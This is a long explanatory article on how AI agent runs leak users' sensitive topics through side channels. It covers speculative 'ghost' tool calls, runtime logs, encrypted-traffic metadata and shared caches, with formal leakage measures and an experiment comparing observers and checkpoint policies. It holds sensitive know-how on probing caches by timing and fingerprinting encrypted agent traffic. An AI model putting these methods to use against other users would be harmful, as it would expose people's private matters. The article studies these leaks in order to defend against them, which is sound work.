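# Side channels that reveal what an AI agent is doing: runtime logs, network metadata and shared caches

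## How an agent runs, and who can observe it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a company database. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a draft standard for recording what such programs do, gives two examples of what an agent might do: email a colleague and make a financial transaction on the user's behalf. A tool call is one request from the agent to a tool, and it has a tool name, arguments (such as search terms) and a destination. The trace is the ordered record of the tool calls in one run.

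Many of these calls leave the user's machine. One company runs the model, another runs the search engine, a telecoms company carries the messages, and the agent's own software usually keeps a log. An observer is any party other than the user that sees part of a run.

A side channel is a by-product of a computation, such as its timing or the size of its messages, that reveals something about content the observer cannot read. In a breach, by contrast, the observer reads the content itself, for example by copying a database of prompts. Access controls and encryption are the usual answer to a breach, but they can leave sizes and timings unchanged. Side channels are older than agents. A draft from the IRTF, a research body that works alongside the Internet's standards organisation, covers website fingerprinting, the practice of working out from encrypted traffic what someone is doing online. It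 lists attacks on web browsing, social media clients and Netflix streams.

### One request, step by step

*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a user asks an agent what the penalty is for breaking a lease early. The agent in it works in an ordinary way, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

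The agent starts by assembling a prompt, the text that goes to the model. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on permissions, the folder the user is working in and, at the end, the user's message. The agent sends all of this to the model provider, which now has the full lease question. The network carrier has seen the size of the message and the provider's address. The agent's own software has probably added an entry to the runtime log, its record of the agent's calls, decisions and durations.

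The provider's server turns the text into tokens, which are whole numbers standing for words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. The model then works in two phases, as *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang et al., 2024) explains. In the prefill phase, it processes the entire prompt and produces the first output token. In the decoding phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. The server can send the output once it is complete, which may take several seconds, or stream each piece as soon as it is produced. Most chat products stream because people dislike waiting at a blank screen. Codex receives its replies as a series of small events, some carrying a single word.

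The model outputs either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. For the lease question, it requests a web search with the query "tenant rights lease termination penalty". The model can't run the search itself, so the agent does. The search company now has the query in its own logs too, and the carrier has seen a second destination.

When the results arrive, the agent appends the call and its output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. As of January 2026, Codex re-sent the full history every time, partly to support customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. The requests therefore get longer each round, and the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. A single user message can set off hundreds of tool calls. If the history gets close to the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter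 version. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call.

Waiting for each result is slow, so some agents guess which calls they will need and send them early. In the lease example, the agent sends three calls within a quarter of a second: a search on tenants' rights, a search for available apartments nearby, and a request for current personal loan rates. It uses only the first in its answer. The other two are ghost tool calls, which are sent early on a guess and never used, and the agent cannot take them back. The user never mentioned moving out or borrowing money, but a search company and a loan-rates service now have requests suggesting the user might be planning both.

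### Who sees what

Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish five observers: the provider, the network, the runtime log, the co-tenant (another customer whose work runs on the same shared service or hardware) and the auditor. In their threat model, they assume the company that runs the model is trusted, although they acknowledge that a remote model provider sees the user's input before any safeguard on tool calls can act. This exposure matters a great deal to a user with a sensitive question, so the table gives the model provider its own row.

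| Observer | In the lease example | Fields it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | The search company; the loan-rates service | Tool and address called, customer account, arguments, times, sizes |
| Model provider | The company that runs the language model | User's message, instructions, tool definitions, earlier calls and their results, times |
| Network carrier | The user's internet provider or office network | Destinations, times, sizes, retries, overall shape of the traffic; no encrypted content |
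| Holder of the runtime log | The firm that operates the agent, or its monitoring supplier | Up to the full trace: abandoned calls, arguments, cache labels, durations |
| Co-tenant | A stranger using the same model server | Indirect effects on its own requests: what the cache holds, queueing delays, waits for a busy resource, used-up rate limits |
| Auditor | A reviewer who arrives afterwards | Whatever the runtime log kept |

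The rows can overlap. A large cloud company might run the model, host the search tool and store the logs. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) adds two vantage points: relays that forward messages between agents, and registries, the directories in which agents look up other agents and tools. A registry operator sees the lookup before any work has begun. Dangol also checked who hosts the agent endpoints listed in the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Three companies (Cloudflare, Amazon and Google) handled incoming traffic for 75% of the 1,424 endpoints. Companies as well as spy agencies can therefore have a broad view, though each host sees only the traffic coming into the servers it fronts and not everything else those agents do.

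### What encryption in transit leaves visible

Agents mostly reach models and tools over HTTPS, which relies on Transport Layer Security (TLS). The current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), states that once two machines have set up a connection, only the endpoints can see the data sent over it. TLS does not hide the length of the data, though the endpoints can choose to obscure it by adding padding.

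So the carrier in the lease example can see a connection to a model provider, then one to a search engine and one to a loan-rates service, then more traffic to the model provider. It can also see the time, direction and size of every transfer, but it cannot read the question or the search terms. If the server streams an answer in many small pieces, the traffic can reveal something about their length and timing, whereas a single complete reply would show only the total size.

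A client normally sends the name of its destination unencrypted when it opens a connection. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues call this perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted, and they specify an extension that encrypts it. With the extension, a carrier can see which hosting provider the client contacted but not which of the sites hosted there. However, the client looks up the site's numerical address before connecting, and an unencrypted lookup reveals the name. The address itself also reveals the name if only one site uses it.

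Names tend to reveal more about agents than about ordinary browsing. Dangol points out that agent endpoints and tools often have names that describe their function, such as "payments" or "contract-review". A carrier that sees a service with "loan-rates" in its name learns part of what the agent is doing without measuring any packets, whereas it learns very little from seeing a general search engine, as in the lease example.

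TLS encrypts traffic only as far as the endpoint, the machine where the encryption ends. That machine may belong to a hosting company and sit in front of the tool provider's own server. If so, the hosting company can read the traffic even though TLS is working as designed.

### What a runtime log holds

Developers keep runtime logs to find faults and control costs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in development, gives a fair idea of what these logs contain. The log of each model call must include the type of operation and the provider's name, along with the model's name and a conversation identifier where available. The standard recommends recording the server's address, the number of input and output tokens, and how many input tokens came from a cache. Prompts and answers are optional, and those fields carry a warning that they probably contain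 sensitive information.

A log that follows the defaults would contain nothing the user wrote. For the lease question, it would show a few calls to a named model, with token counts, durations and an identifier linking the calls. An observer would have to infer the topic from these details, so the log would be a side channel in the strict sense.

OpenTelemetry also defines optional fields for the arguments of a tool call and the text of a retrieval query. With the arguments switched on, the log contains "tenant rights lease termination penalty" word for word, and an outsider who obtains it has committed a plain breach. Mohammadi and colleagues test an intermediate log that keeps summaries. It records the tool's name, up to twenty characters of each argument, the agent's decision about the call and the duration to within a tenth of a second. Cutting the lease query to twenty characters still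 leaves "tenant rights lease".

A runtime log therefore falls somewhere between a side channel and a breach, depending on what the developer chose to record. A claim that "logs leak" means little unless we know whether the log held content, summaries or only timings.

### Why strangers share a model server

Running a large language model takes a lot of computing power and memory, so providers serve many customers from the same machines. Song and colleagues describe two common arrangements. Customers may send requests directly to a public model service, or they may use an application, such as a document summariser, whose developer forwards all its users' requests to such a service. In the second arrangement, the requests generally travel under the developer's single account, so a provider that keeps accounts separate would still treat all the application's users as one customer.

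Shared machines invite shared work. For every token in a prompt, the model computes intermediate results that it needs for all later tokens, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that open with the same thousand tokens thus need identical results for the whole of that opening. A prefix cache stores this work and reuses it when a later prompt opens the same way. What it stores is half-finished computation. (A semantic cache, which some services add, stores finished answers and returns them to questions with a similar meaning.)

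Caching saves so much, especially for agents that re-send their history every round, that providers are unlikely to give it up readily. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and Bolin explains that cache hits make the computation needed to run the model grow linearly instead of quadratically. For Anthropic's Claude, Song and colleagues cite reductions of up to 90% in cost and 85% in delay on long prompts.

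A co-tenant can measure the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. This delay is shorter on a cache hit, because the server skips part of the prefill phase that it would run in full on a cache miss. A co-tenant can send a probe, a request used only to learn from its timing whether something is cached. A quick reply suggests that someone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

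This works only if both customers' requests use the same cache and the time saved is distinguishable from the normal variation in a busy server's response times. The server may also cache the co-tenant's probes, so a later quick reply might reflect an earlier probe instead of the other customer's request. The match must also be exact from the first token. Bolin lists changes that cause a miss, such as a different set of tools or a different working folder, and an early version of Codex lost cache hits because it listed some tools in an inconsistent order. In a prompt built like Codex's, the folder name comes before the user's question, so a co-tenant who guessed the lease question exactly but got the folder wrong would see no hit on the question. A simple chatbot doesn't present this problem, because every user's prompt opens with the same fixed instructions.

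### How researchers score an observer

In most experiments in this field, an observer sees part of a run and tries to name the hidden sensitive topic. The recovery rate is the share of runs in which it names the topic correctly. This rate means little unless it is compared with the success rate of guessing. With *N* equally common topics, guessing succeeds in 1/*N* of runs, so a recovery rate of 25% is no better than chance if there are four topics but far above it if there are 150, where chance is about 0.7%. Mohammadi and colleagues sometimes rescale a recovery rate *r* as (*r* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*), which gives zero at chance level and one for a perfect score. If some topics are more common than others, guessing can succeed more often than 1/*N*. For example, when half of all runs concern housing, an observer that always answers "housing" is right half the time.

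Whether the observer has a list of possible topics matters nearly as much. In a closed-world test, the observer's list always includes the true answer, so it only has to pick the best match. In an open-world test, the observer must name the topic without a list, or cope with runs that match nothing on its list. Scores are usually much lower in open-world tests, which are closer to the situation of a carrier or co-tenant who has no idea what a stranger is doing. Many observers also need labelled examples, which are earlier runs whose task is known, to learn what each topic looks like. Researchers can produce these at will in a laboratory, but an outsider may have no way to get them for the particular agent it is watching.

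Two further measures apply when the observer must decide whether a run is sensitive. The true positive rate is the share of sensitive runs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake. The test's design can inflate the false positive rate, because an observer that must always choose from a list of sensitive topics will flag every harmless run. In one test by Mohammadi and colleagues, the false positive rate fell from 100% to 6% when they added "none" to the list.

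When a topic is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most of an observer's alarms wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 agent runs concern a broken lease, and that an observer catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. The observer correctly flags 90 runs but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so about 85% of its alarms are wrong.

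## Formal models of what an observer can learn

An agent that sends tool calls before it knows it needs them reveals more to outsiders than one that waits. Mohammadi and colleagues model this difference by comparing two traces. The issued trace, *S*, contains every tool call the agent sent, in order. The committed trace, *C*, contains only the calls whose results or effects the agent went on to use. A ghost tool call is one that appears in *S* but not in *C*.

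Each observer records only part of a trace, and *Oᵢ*(*S*) stands for the part that observer *i* can record. For a search company, this includes the text of every search sent to that company and nothing about calls to anyone else. *Oᵢ*(*C*) is what the same observer would have recorded if the agent had never guessed. The added exposure, Δᵢ, is whatever appears in the real record but not in the hypothetical one:

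Δᵢ = *Oᵢ*(*S*) − *Oᵢ*(*C*)

Removing the ghost calls from the real record would not give *Oᵢ*(*C*), because guessing also affects the other calls. Early calls fill caches, use up rate limits and change when later calls go out. To get *Oᵢ*(*C*), a researcher has to run the agent again with guessing switched off.

### The lease example in the model

In the lease example, *S* has three calls, which the agent sends after 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25 seconds. *C* has only the first call, the search on tenants' rights.

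| Observer | Queries it holds afterwards | Queries it would hold without guessing | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | "tenant rights lease termination penalty"; "available apartments near me" | "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | The apartment search |
| Loan-rates service | "current personal loan rates" | None | The loan request |

Mohammadi and colleagues treat the providers as one class of observer and infer the user's supposed plans from the two ghost calls together. But each provider receives only one of the calls. The loan-rates service receives an ordinary request that doesn't mention housing. Only an observer with access to both calls could draw the full inference, such as the holder of the runtime log or two companies that pool their records.

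The example also leaves out a timing difference. The agent sent the tenants' rights search early as well, before it had settled on a plan, so a search company that records times logs that search earlier than it otherwise would have. The definition counts this difference in Δᵢ even though the call was not a ghost.

Δᵢ measures only the exposure that guessing adds, so an agent whose Δᵢ is zero can still reveal a great deal. The tenants' rights search is probably the most revealing of the three calls, but apart from its timing, it adds nothing to Δᵢ because the agent would have sent it anyway.

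### Why cleaning up afterwards is too late

Agent software can prevent or undo many effects of a wrong guess, for example by holding back an email until the plan is settled or cancelling a booking it no longer needs. However, Mohammadi and colleagues' first proposition is that once a ghost call has left something in an observer's records, no step taken after the agent settles on its plan can remove it from what the observer has already seen.

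Clean-up on the agent's side doesn't remove the record on someone else's machine. By the time the agent determines that it doesn't need the apartment search, the search company already has the query, the account it came from and the time it was sent.

The proposition assumes that the call reveals something to the observer, which a lookup in a local file might not do, and that the observer keeps its record where the agent's software cannot change or delete it. A search company's log meets the second condition. A runtime log that the agent's operator can edit before anyone reads it does not, unless the software has already copied the entry to an outside monitoring supplier. A provider might agree to delete its logs on request, but this would limit only what later readers could learn.

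This nearly restates the assumptions, but it implies that any control on ghost calls has to act before the call goes out. Mohammadi and colleagues also prove that a checkpoint placed before the call can keep forbidden information out of Δᵢ. Their proof requires that every call and every log entry passes through the checkpoint, that the checkpoint labels sensitive content correctly, and that rewriting a query removes its sensitive part.

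Computer processors have a similar problem. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a processor guesses the outcome of a test and carries on instead of waiting for it. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched leaves traces in its cache, from which the Spectre attacks recover secrets. Fabian and colleagues call a program secure if guessing never lets an observer tell apart two starting states that the observer could not otherwise tell apart. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between *Oᵢ*(*S*) and *Oᵢ*(*C*). One of the fixes they verify also acts early, by masking a memory address before the processor uses it.

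Their guarantee is stronger, however, because they analyse a processor that guesses wrong every time and show that a program that is safe in this worst case is also safe under a large class of other guessing strategies. The trace model has no such worst case. Δᵢ describes the guesses that one agent made in one run, and a different agent given the same question might make guesses that reveal more.

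### Why a read-only call still discloses

A natural safeguard is to let an agent guess only with tools that look things up and change nothing. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents for spoken conversation, where a reply needs to start within about a second to feel natural. The agent begins calling tools while the user is still talking. The designers sort the tools by hand into those that only read, which may run at once, and those that change something, which must wait until the user has finished and the agent has stopped revising its plan. If the user later says something that makes an early lookup irrelevant, the agent discards the result, provided it has not yet taken it in.

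The rule protects against the harm it was designed for, an irreversible action taken on half a sentence. But it would allow all three calls in the lease example, because they are all lookups. In their second proposition, Mohammadi and colleagues make the general point that read-only permission does not make a guess private. A call can disclose information through its arguments, its destination or metadata such as its timing, whether or not the tool changes anything. A search routed to a hospital's oncology collection reveals a topic even if the query is blank.

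The proposition is only that read-only calls *can* disclose information, so a single example proves it. It holds only if some observer outside the trusted software receives part of the call. Reading a calendar stored on the user's own phone, for example, need not disclose anything.

The point holds for calls the agent needs as well as for guesses. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs entirely on the user's device. When asked about the weather at "my doctor's office", the agent sends the office's exact coordinates to a weather service. Guessing adds calls about things the user never asked for, and in a spoken conversation it can add calls about things the user was about to take back.

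### Messages between agents

So far the most informative observer has been a provider that can read the query. Dangol removes that advantage. In this model, agents belonging to different organisations send one another messages, and the encryption is perfect, so an observer learns nothing from the content. Each message *m* still shows five things:

obs(*m*) = (source, destination, time, length, direction)

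Anything that leaks in this model is therefore something that better encryption of content would not fix.

Over time these records form a communication graph, in which each point is an agent and each line shows when and how often two agents were in contact and how much data they exchanged. Hiding the content of messages does not hide this graph, because a network can't deliver a message without an address, and if an agent keeps the same address, everyone who handles its messages can link them. Dangol presents this as an observation rather than a theorem, since it follows almost directly from the definitions.

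Suppose one agent delegates work to another using A2A, a protocol for agents from different makers. The directory's operator can see the first agent look up the second. The carrier can see the connection, the time and size of the request, and the rhythm of the progress updates. If the second agent sends notifications, the carrier can also see the address at which the first agent receives them. If the agents' names show that they handle sanctions screening, payment settlement and contract review, an observer could reasonably guess, without reading the task, that someone is putting together a cross-border deal.

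The model assumes stable addresses. If an agent used a new, unlinkable identifier for each interaction, an observer could no longer use addresses to link its messages, but could still see their lengths and times.

### Who can watch, and how quickly they can act

Dangol argues that agent traffic is not unusually revealing. Many large websites consist of small programs called microservices that call one another in regular patterns. When Dangol ran the same classifier on both kinds of traffic, it recognised microservice workflows at least as well as agent workflows. The argument for treating agents differently rests on who can watch and what they can do with what they see.

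Microservice traffic mostly stays inside one company's data centre, where only the operator is well placed to watch it and already has the data. Agents, however, find and call one another across organisations, so carriers, relays and directories can see the outline of a task they have no part in.

Agents also act without waiting for a person to approve each step. An observer that recognises a familiar task from its first few messages may be able to interfere before the task is finished, for example by bidding first for the same item. Dangol compares this to front-running on decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges, where traders watch for pending transactions and place their own first. Those traders can read the transactions, whereas an observer of agents' encrypted messages would have only metadata.

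How much is the metadata worth to such an observer? Dangol models this as a game. Suppose that 100 tasks are under way, that ten of them are of the type the observer wants, and that it has the means to interfere with ten. Picking at random, it would hit one target on average. With perfect knowledge it would hit all ten. If the metadata lets it hit six, it has gained five of the nine extra targets available, which gives a "capture ratio" of 5/9, or about 0.56. When the number of picks equals the number of targets, the general formula is

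capture ratio = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *q* is the share of the observer's picks that are targets and *p* is the share of all tasks that are targets. The observer's accuracy on the other 90 tasks does not appear in the formula. An observer that misidentifies most of what it sees can still do damage if it is right about the few tasks it is most sure of. On the other hand, metadata helps only to the extent that a task's value depends on its type. If some payments are worth thousands of times more than others and they all look alike from outside, recognising a payment gives little help in choosing which one to target.

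The weak point in the argument is that Dangol compares agents with website visits, microservices and cryptocurrency exchanges. Conventional programs have long called other companies' services over the internet, often with no person approving each call, and an outside carrier can watch those calls just as well. Agents may well make such traffic more common and more varied, but crossing organisational boundaries at machine speed is not new. The argument also holds only if the observer can interfere as well as watch.

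### Measuring how well an observer can tell two cases apart

Δᵢ lists what an observer gains but doesn't measure how useful it is. If an agent sends the same weather lookup in every run, each lookup adds an entry to Δᵢ, but the weather service learns nothing about the topic of the user's request. A measure of usefulness has to compare what the observer sees for different topics.

The standard measure is the total variation distance. For each thing the observer might see, take the difference between its probabilities in the two cases, ignoring the sign. Add up the differences and halve the total. Suppose that a run concerns either a lease or a recipe, with equal probability, and that a carrier can see only whether the first reply is short, medium or long (the numbers are invented):

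| First reply | Probability if lease | Probability if recipe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Long | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The differences add up to 0.8, and the distance is half that, 0.4. The carrier's best strategy is to answer "lease" for a short reply and "recipe" for a long one, and to toss a coin for a medium one. With this strategy, the carrier is right 70% of the time. In *Isonomy*, a study of timing leaks from shared prefix caches, Sun and Xiao (2026) use the general rule that if the distance between two equally likely cases is ε, no method can guess correctly with a probability above (1 + ε)/2. They call ε the observer's advantage. It is zero if the two cases look identical and one if the observer can always tell them apart.

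Dangol defines advantage in the same way, for an observer that must say which of two workflows produced the messages it saw. The measure also works for longer lists of topics. If no two topics on a list of ten have a distance above 0.05, an observer can name the right one in at most 15% of runs, compared with 10% by guessing. Dangol shows that the advantage is zero only if addresses, message sizes, times and the number of messages all look the same for every task, because an observer can use whichever of them still differs.

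A distance applies only to the observation used to calculate it. If the carrier in the example could also time the replies, its advantage might be higher. It also grows with repetition: if the carrier sees two independent runs on the same topic, the distance rises from 0.4 to 0.56, and the best guess is right 78% of the time. Repetition does not always help, however. When an observer probes a prefix cache, its first probe may itself store the prefix, so Sun and Xiao define advantage for a single probe. (They also prove a bound on what a hit reveals through its effect on other customers' requests.)

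Nor does the distance take account of how common each case is, so the problem of false alarms on rare topics remains.

### From a possible leak to an actual one

Formal models are good at showing where information can flow. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove that encrypted traffic must leak some information under three fairly ordinary conditions: two activities differ on average in some measurable feature of their traffic, encryption and the network don't disturb that feature enough to hide the difference, and the observer can measure part of what remains. Hiding the difference would use more bandwidth or add delay, so a system built for speed will tend to meet these conditions.

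The observer may learn very little, though. Suppose the feature runs from −1 to 1 and an average difference of 0.2 reaches the observer. The theorem then guarantees only about 0.007 bits of information, compared with one bit for the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The guaranteed total variation distance is 0.1, which is enough to guess correctly 55% of the time.

Real leakage can be much larger than the proved minimum. *Inevitability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage in the Multi-Class Setting* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), a follow-up that covers many activities and active defences, compares its lower bound with the leakage measured in recorded visits to 95 websites. The measured leakage was about 15 times the bound without a defence, and 122 times under FRONT, a defence that adds dummy packets near the start of a visit. Much of the gap under FRONT arose because a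 site contributes nothing to the bound once the defence has altered its traffic enough, even if the site still leaks. The measurements used only three coarse features of the traffic, so an observer using more features might have learned more.

Total variation distance, by contrast, can overstate what a real observer could learn, because it describes the best possible observer, who knows exactly how often each task produces each pattern. A real observer has to learn those frequencies from labelled examples, and may have few or none. For example, Dangol's classifier did well on workflows it had already seen but fell close to chance on new combinations of agents. The distance could therefore still be large when a classifier does badly in a test, and an observer with better examples could do better.

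## One experiment that compared logs, network metadata and a shared cache

Scores from different side-channel experiments are hard to compare because each experiment has its own tasks and list of possible answers. Mohammadi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing what several observers could infer from the same set of agent runs.

### Tasks, agent and observers

The main set has 30 tasks. Each has a hidden label naming a sensitive topic in health, law, employment, finance, security or relationships. The researchers used a language model to expand each template of a sensitive topic into a full request, then removed requests that were too similar.

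The agent's planner was also a language model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main tests. It proposed calls that might be useful, estimated how likely it was to need each one, and then chose a plan. The five simulated tools were web search, document retrieval, a calendar, a customer database and email search. In a typical run the planner proposed eight calls, and on average it left 82% of its proposals out of the plan. An agent that sent every proposed call would send more than four ghost tool calls for each call it needed.

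A checkpoint between the planner and the tools applied one of twelve policies, which ranged from sending every guess to not guessing at all. A language model then acted as the observer. It received the 30 labels and the part of the record visible from one vantage point, and had to choose a label without any labelled examples. In this closed-world test, picking a label at random succeeds in one run in 30, a rate of 0.033. The cache test was smaller, with nine tasks.

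| Observer | What it could see | Recovery rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | The full calls | 0.26 | 0.033 |
| Holder of the runtime log | Tool names, up to 20 characters of each argument, the checkpoint's decisions, durations to the nearest 0.1 seconds | 0.24 | 0.033 |
| Network carrier | Host, port, size and timing | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| Co-tenant with probes built from the known labels | Cache hits and misses | 9 of 9 | 0.11 |
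| Co-tenant with probes learned from other tasks | Cache hits and misses | 0 of 9 | 0.11 |

The first three rates are averages over all twelve policies, some of which hide almost everything. They are useful for comparing observers, so long as the reader knows that they understate what an unprotected agent reveals. When the agent sent every guess unchanged, Opus 4.7, as the observer, recovered the topic from the provider's view in 49% of runs.

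### Why twenty characters were enough

The log observer did about as well as a provider that could read every call in full. The gap between them was 0.02, which is within sampling error for 360 runs (thirty tasks under twelve policies). The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that shortening the arguments helped.

Agents tend to write short queries that start with the subject. The words cut from the lease query, "termination penalty", only add detail to an already clear topic. A run also contains several calls, so it matters less if one query starts with uninformative words when the next starts with the name of a disease.

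To find out which fields gave the topic away, Mohammadi and colleagues hid parts of the provider's view on nine tasks:

| Fields the observer could see | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| Tool names, arguments and destinations | 9 of 9 |
| Tool names and arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Tool names and destinations | 5 of 9 |
| Tool names only | 3 of 9 |

Nine tasks are too few for precise estimates, but larger tests also show that the arguments alone are enough. Hiding the tool names on the 30-task set left recovery at 0.49. On a set of 150 tasks, replacing every destination with a neutral address changed recovery from 0.113 to 0.127, which is within the noise. In another set of 30 tasks, every tool had a generic address from the start and only the arguments revealed the topic. The observer was right every time, though Mohammadi and colleagues partly attribute this to a shorter list of labels.

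Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, where an observer tried to infer the user's personal attributes. The observer was correct 18.0% of the time with no record of the tool calls, 14.5% with tool descriptions and call order, and 27.7% when the arguments were added.

A log without text is not necessarily safe. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of cleaning agent traces before sharing them. With every method, an observer who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of 240 runs, because every cleaned version kept a row count. The observer in Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment had no such knowledge to match against the numbers in the log.

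If the checkpoint answers a search locally, the search company receives nothing, but the agent's software may still log the original query. Because the log figure is an average over twelve policies, it can't show whether a policy that works against the search company also works against whoever holds the log.

### Why the network observer learned nothing here

In these tests, when a web address revealed a topic, the topic appeared in the path, the part after the host name. TLS hides the path from the carrier, so the only part of the address the carrier could see was the host name, and the host names in this experiment were generic. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not test host names that reveal a topic or separate host names for each customer.

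Timing could add little information in this experiment. In tests with fixed plans, the simulated web search took 200 milliseconds, the calendar 50 and the customer database 80. These delays can reveal which tool the agent called, but the tool names had contributed nothing on the 30-task set. Simulated tools may also lack the variation in reply length and speed that an observer could exploit on a real network.

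The observer was also poorly equipped, because it was a general-purpose language model looking at sizes and times with no labelled examples. Training made a large difference with the provider's view. Pooled over the policies, Opus 4.7 recovered 33% of topics from that view, while a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled runs recovered 65%. The classifier had an unusual advantage, since each label apparently belonged to one task and its examples must therefore have been other runs of the same task. Nobody trained a classifier on the network view.

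The result of 0.04 comes from a test with generic hosts, simulated delays and an untrained observer, so it does not show that encrypted agent traffic is safe. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained classifier that could usually identify which of 50 agents a user was talking to. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025), the agents visited 70 to 140 different domains per question, which gives an observer far more information than calls to a few generic hosts.

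### Why the cache gave both 9 of 9 and 0 of 9

The cache in this experiment stored the results of tool calls under the tool's name and a standardised form of its arguments. It was not a prefix cache. If one customer's agent had searched for "tenant rights lease termination penalty", the same search from another customer would be a cache hit.

A co-tenant can probe such a cache but can't list its contents. In the successful test, the researchers knew the candidate labels and wrote the probes by hand. The observer identified all nine tasks just by checking which probe produced a hit.

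In the other test, the researchers set a task aside for testing, and the observer had to learn its probes from the rest. Each label belonged to a single task, so setting a task aside also removed its label from the examples. An observer that had learned from questions about divorce and diabetes had no reason to probe for leases, so the score of 0 of 9 was close to inevitable. The test doesn't show how well an observer would do after seeing other people's lease questions, which is the more realistic case for a common topic.

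A real observer's success rate could therefore fall outside the range between the two scores. The scores show that the cache held the information and that the observer needed the right probes to extract it. A co-tenant who suspects that a competitor is researching a particular company could write suitable probes, but one who wonders what a stranger is doing would have little idea where to start.

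Caches of this sort are useful in practice, which makes the exposure plausible. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) tested one on records from agents in commercial use. The cache stored search results for ten minutes and reused them for identical queries, which avoided 35.2% of redundant searches. But requiring identical queries makes it harder for an observer to find what others searched for, since "penalty for breaking a lease" would miss an entry for "lease termination penalty". And when many people send the same query, a hit doesn't identify which of them sent it.

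Mohammadi and colleagues also gave the observer more certainty than a real one would have, because their software marked each request as a hit or a miss. A real observer would have to infer this from the delay. For prefix caches, *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the shared opening, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that the signal can be very clear for longer texts on a single server, but its observer must also know the candidate text in advance.

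### Which policies hid the topic

The table gives the provider's recovery rate under each policy, with Opus 4.7 as the observer. In the 150-task test, every policy received the same proposed calls, so differences in the planner's guesses could not affect the comparison. Random guessing among that test's 150 labels would give a recovery rate of about 0.007.

| Policy | What the checkpoint does | Recovery, 30 tasks | Recovery, 150 tasks |
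|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | Sends every guess | 0.49 | 0.104 |
| Allow-list | Sends calls only to approved tools and destinations | 0.49 | 0.104 |
| Read-only | Sends guesses only to tools that change nothing | 0.49 | 0.124 |
| Late scrub | Removes personal identifiers from text after the call | 0.50 | 0.104 |
| Pre-scrub | Applies a similar filter at an earlier stage | 0.47 | 0.118 |
| No guessing | Waits until the plan is settled | 0.34 | 0.080 |
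| Taint | Blocks calls that contain sensitive information | 0.33 | 0.078 |
| Taint by field | Checks each field of a call separately | Not tested | 0.071 |
| Gate | Holds back guesses below a confidence threshold | 0.32 | 0.080 |
| Drop | Refuses calls labelled sensitive | 0.31 | 0.078 |
| Rewrite | Replaces revealing arguments with generic ones | 0.04 | 0.029 |
| Replace | Uses a trusted local substitute for the outside tool | 0.00 | 0.000 |

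The allow-list, the read-only rule and the two scrubbing policies did no better than sending everything. Under the allow-list, an approved search engine still receives the query. The read-only rule, from Hooper and colleagues, allows every search. Scrubbing removes personal identifiers such as names and phone numbers, but "tenant rights lease termination penalty" contains none. Late scrubbing also happens after the provider has received the original.

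On the 150 tasks, the read-only rule did slightly worse than no protection (*p* = 0.035). Mohammadi and colleagues say this is because the rule lets through the lookups that reveal the most. But with no protection, everything is sent, including those lookups. Eleven policies were also compared against the same baseline, so one result at this level could plausibly be due to chance. I think the data show only that the rule failed to help.

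Rewriting and replacing did far better, partly because they also changed calls that the agent needed. Both scored well below "no guessing", an agent that sends no ghost calls at all, which they could not have done by changing ghost calls alone. In one set of runs, the provider received no calls under the replacement policy, so its failure to name the topic is unsurprising.

The test with fixed plans separates the two effects because the calls the agent needed were the same under every policy and only the ghost calls differed. Recovery was 0.97 when the agent sent its guesses, 0.53 when they were rewritten, 0.42 when they were replaced, and 0.44 when the agent did not guess. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that ghost calls leak. Even without them, the one call that still went out revealed the topic in over 40% of runs. With a real planner, guessing had a smaller effect. Recovery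 was 0.49 with guessing and 0.34 without it on the 30 tasks, and 0.104 and 0.080 on the 150, where the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The order of the five policies in the middle of the table means little, because the differences between them are all smaller than the difference between the gate's own two scores. The gate scored 0.080 in the main comparison and 0.047 in a separate analysis of the same 150 tasks at the same threshold.

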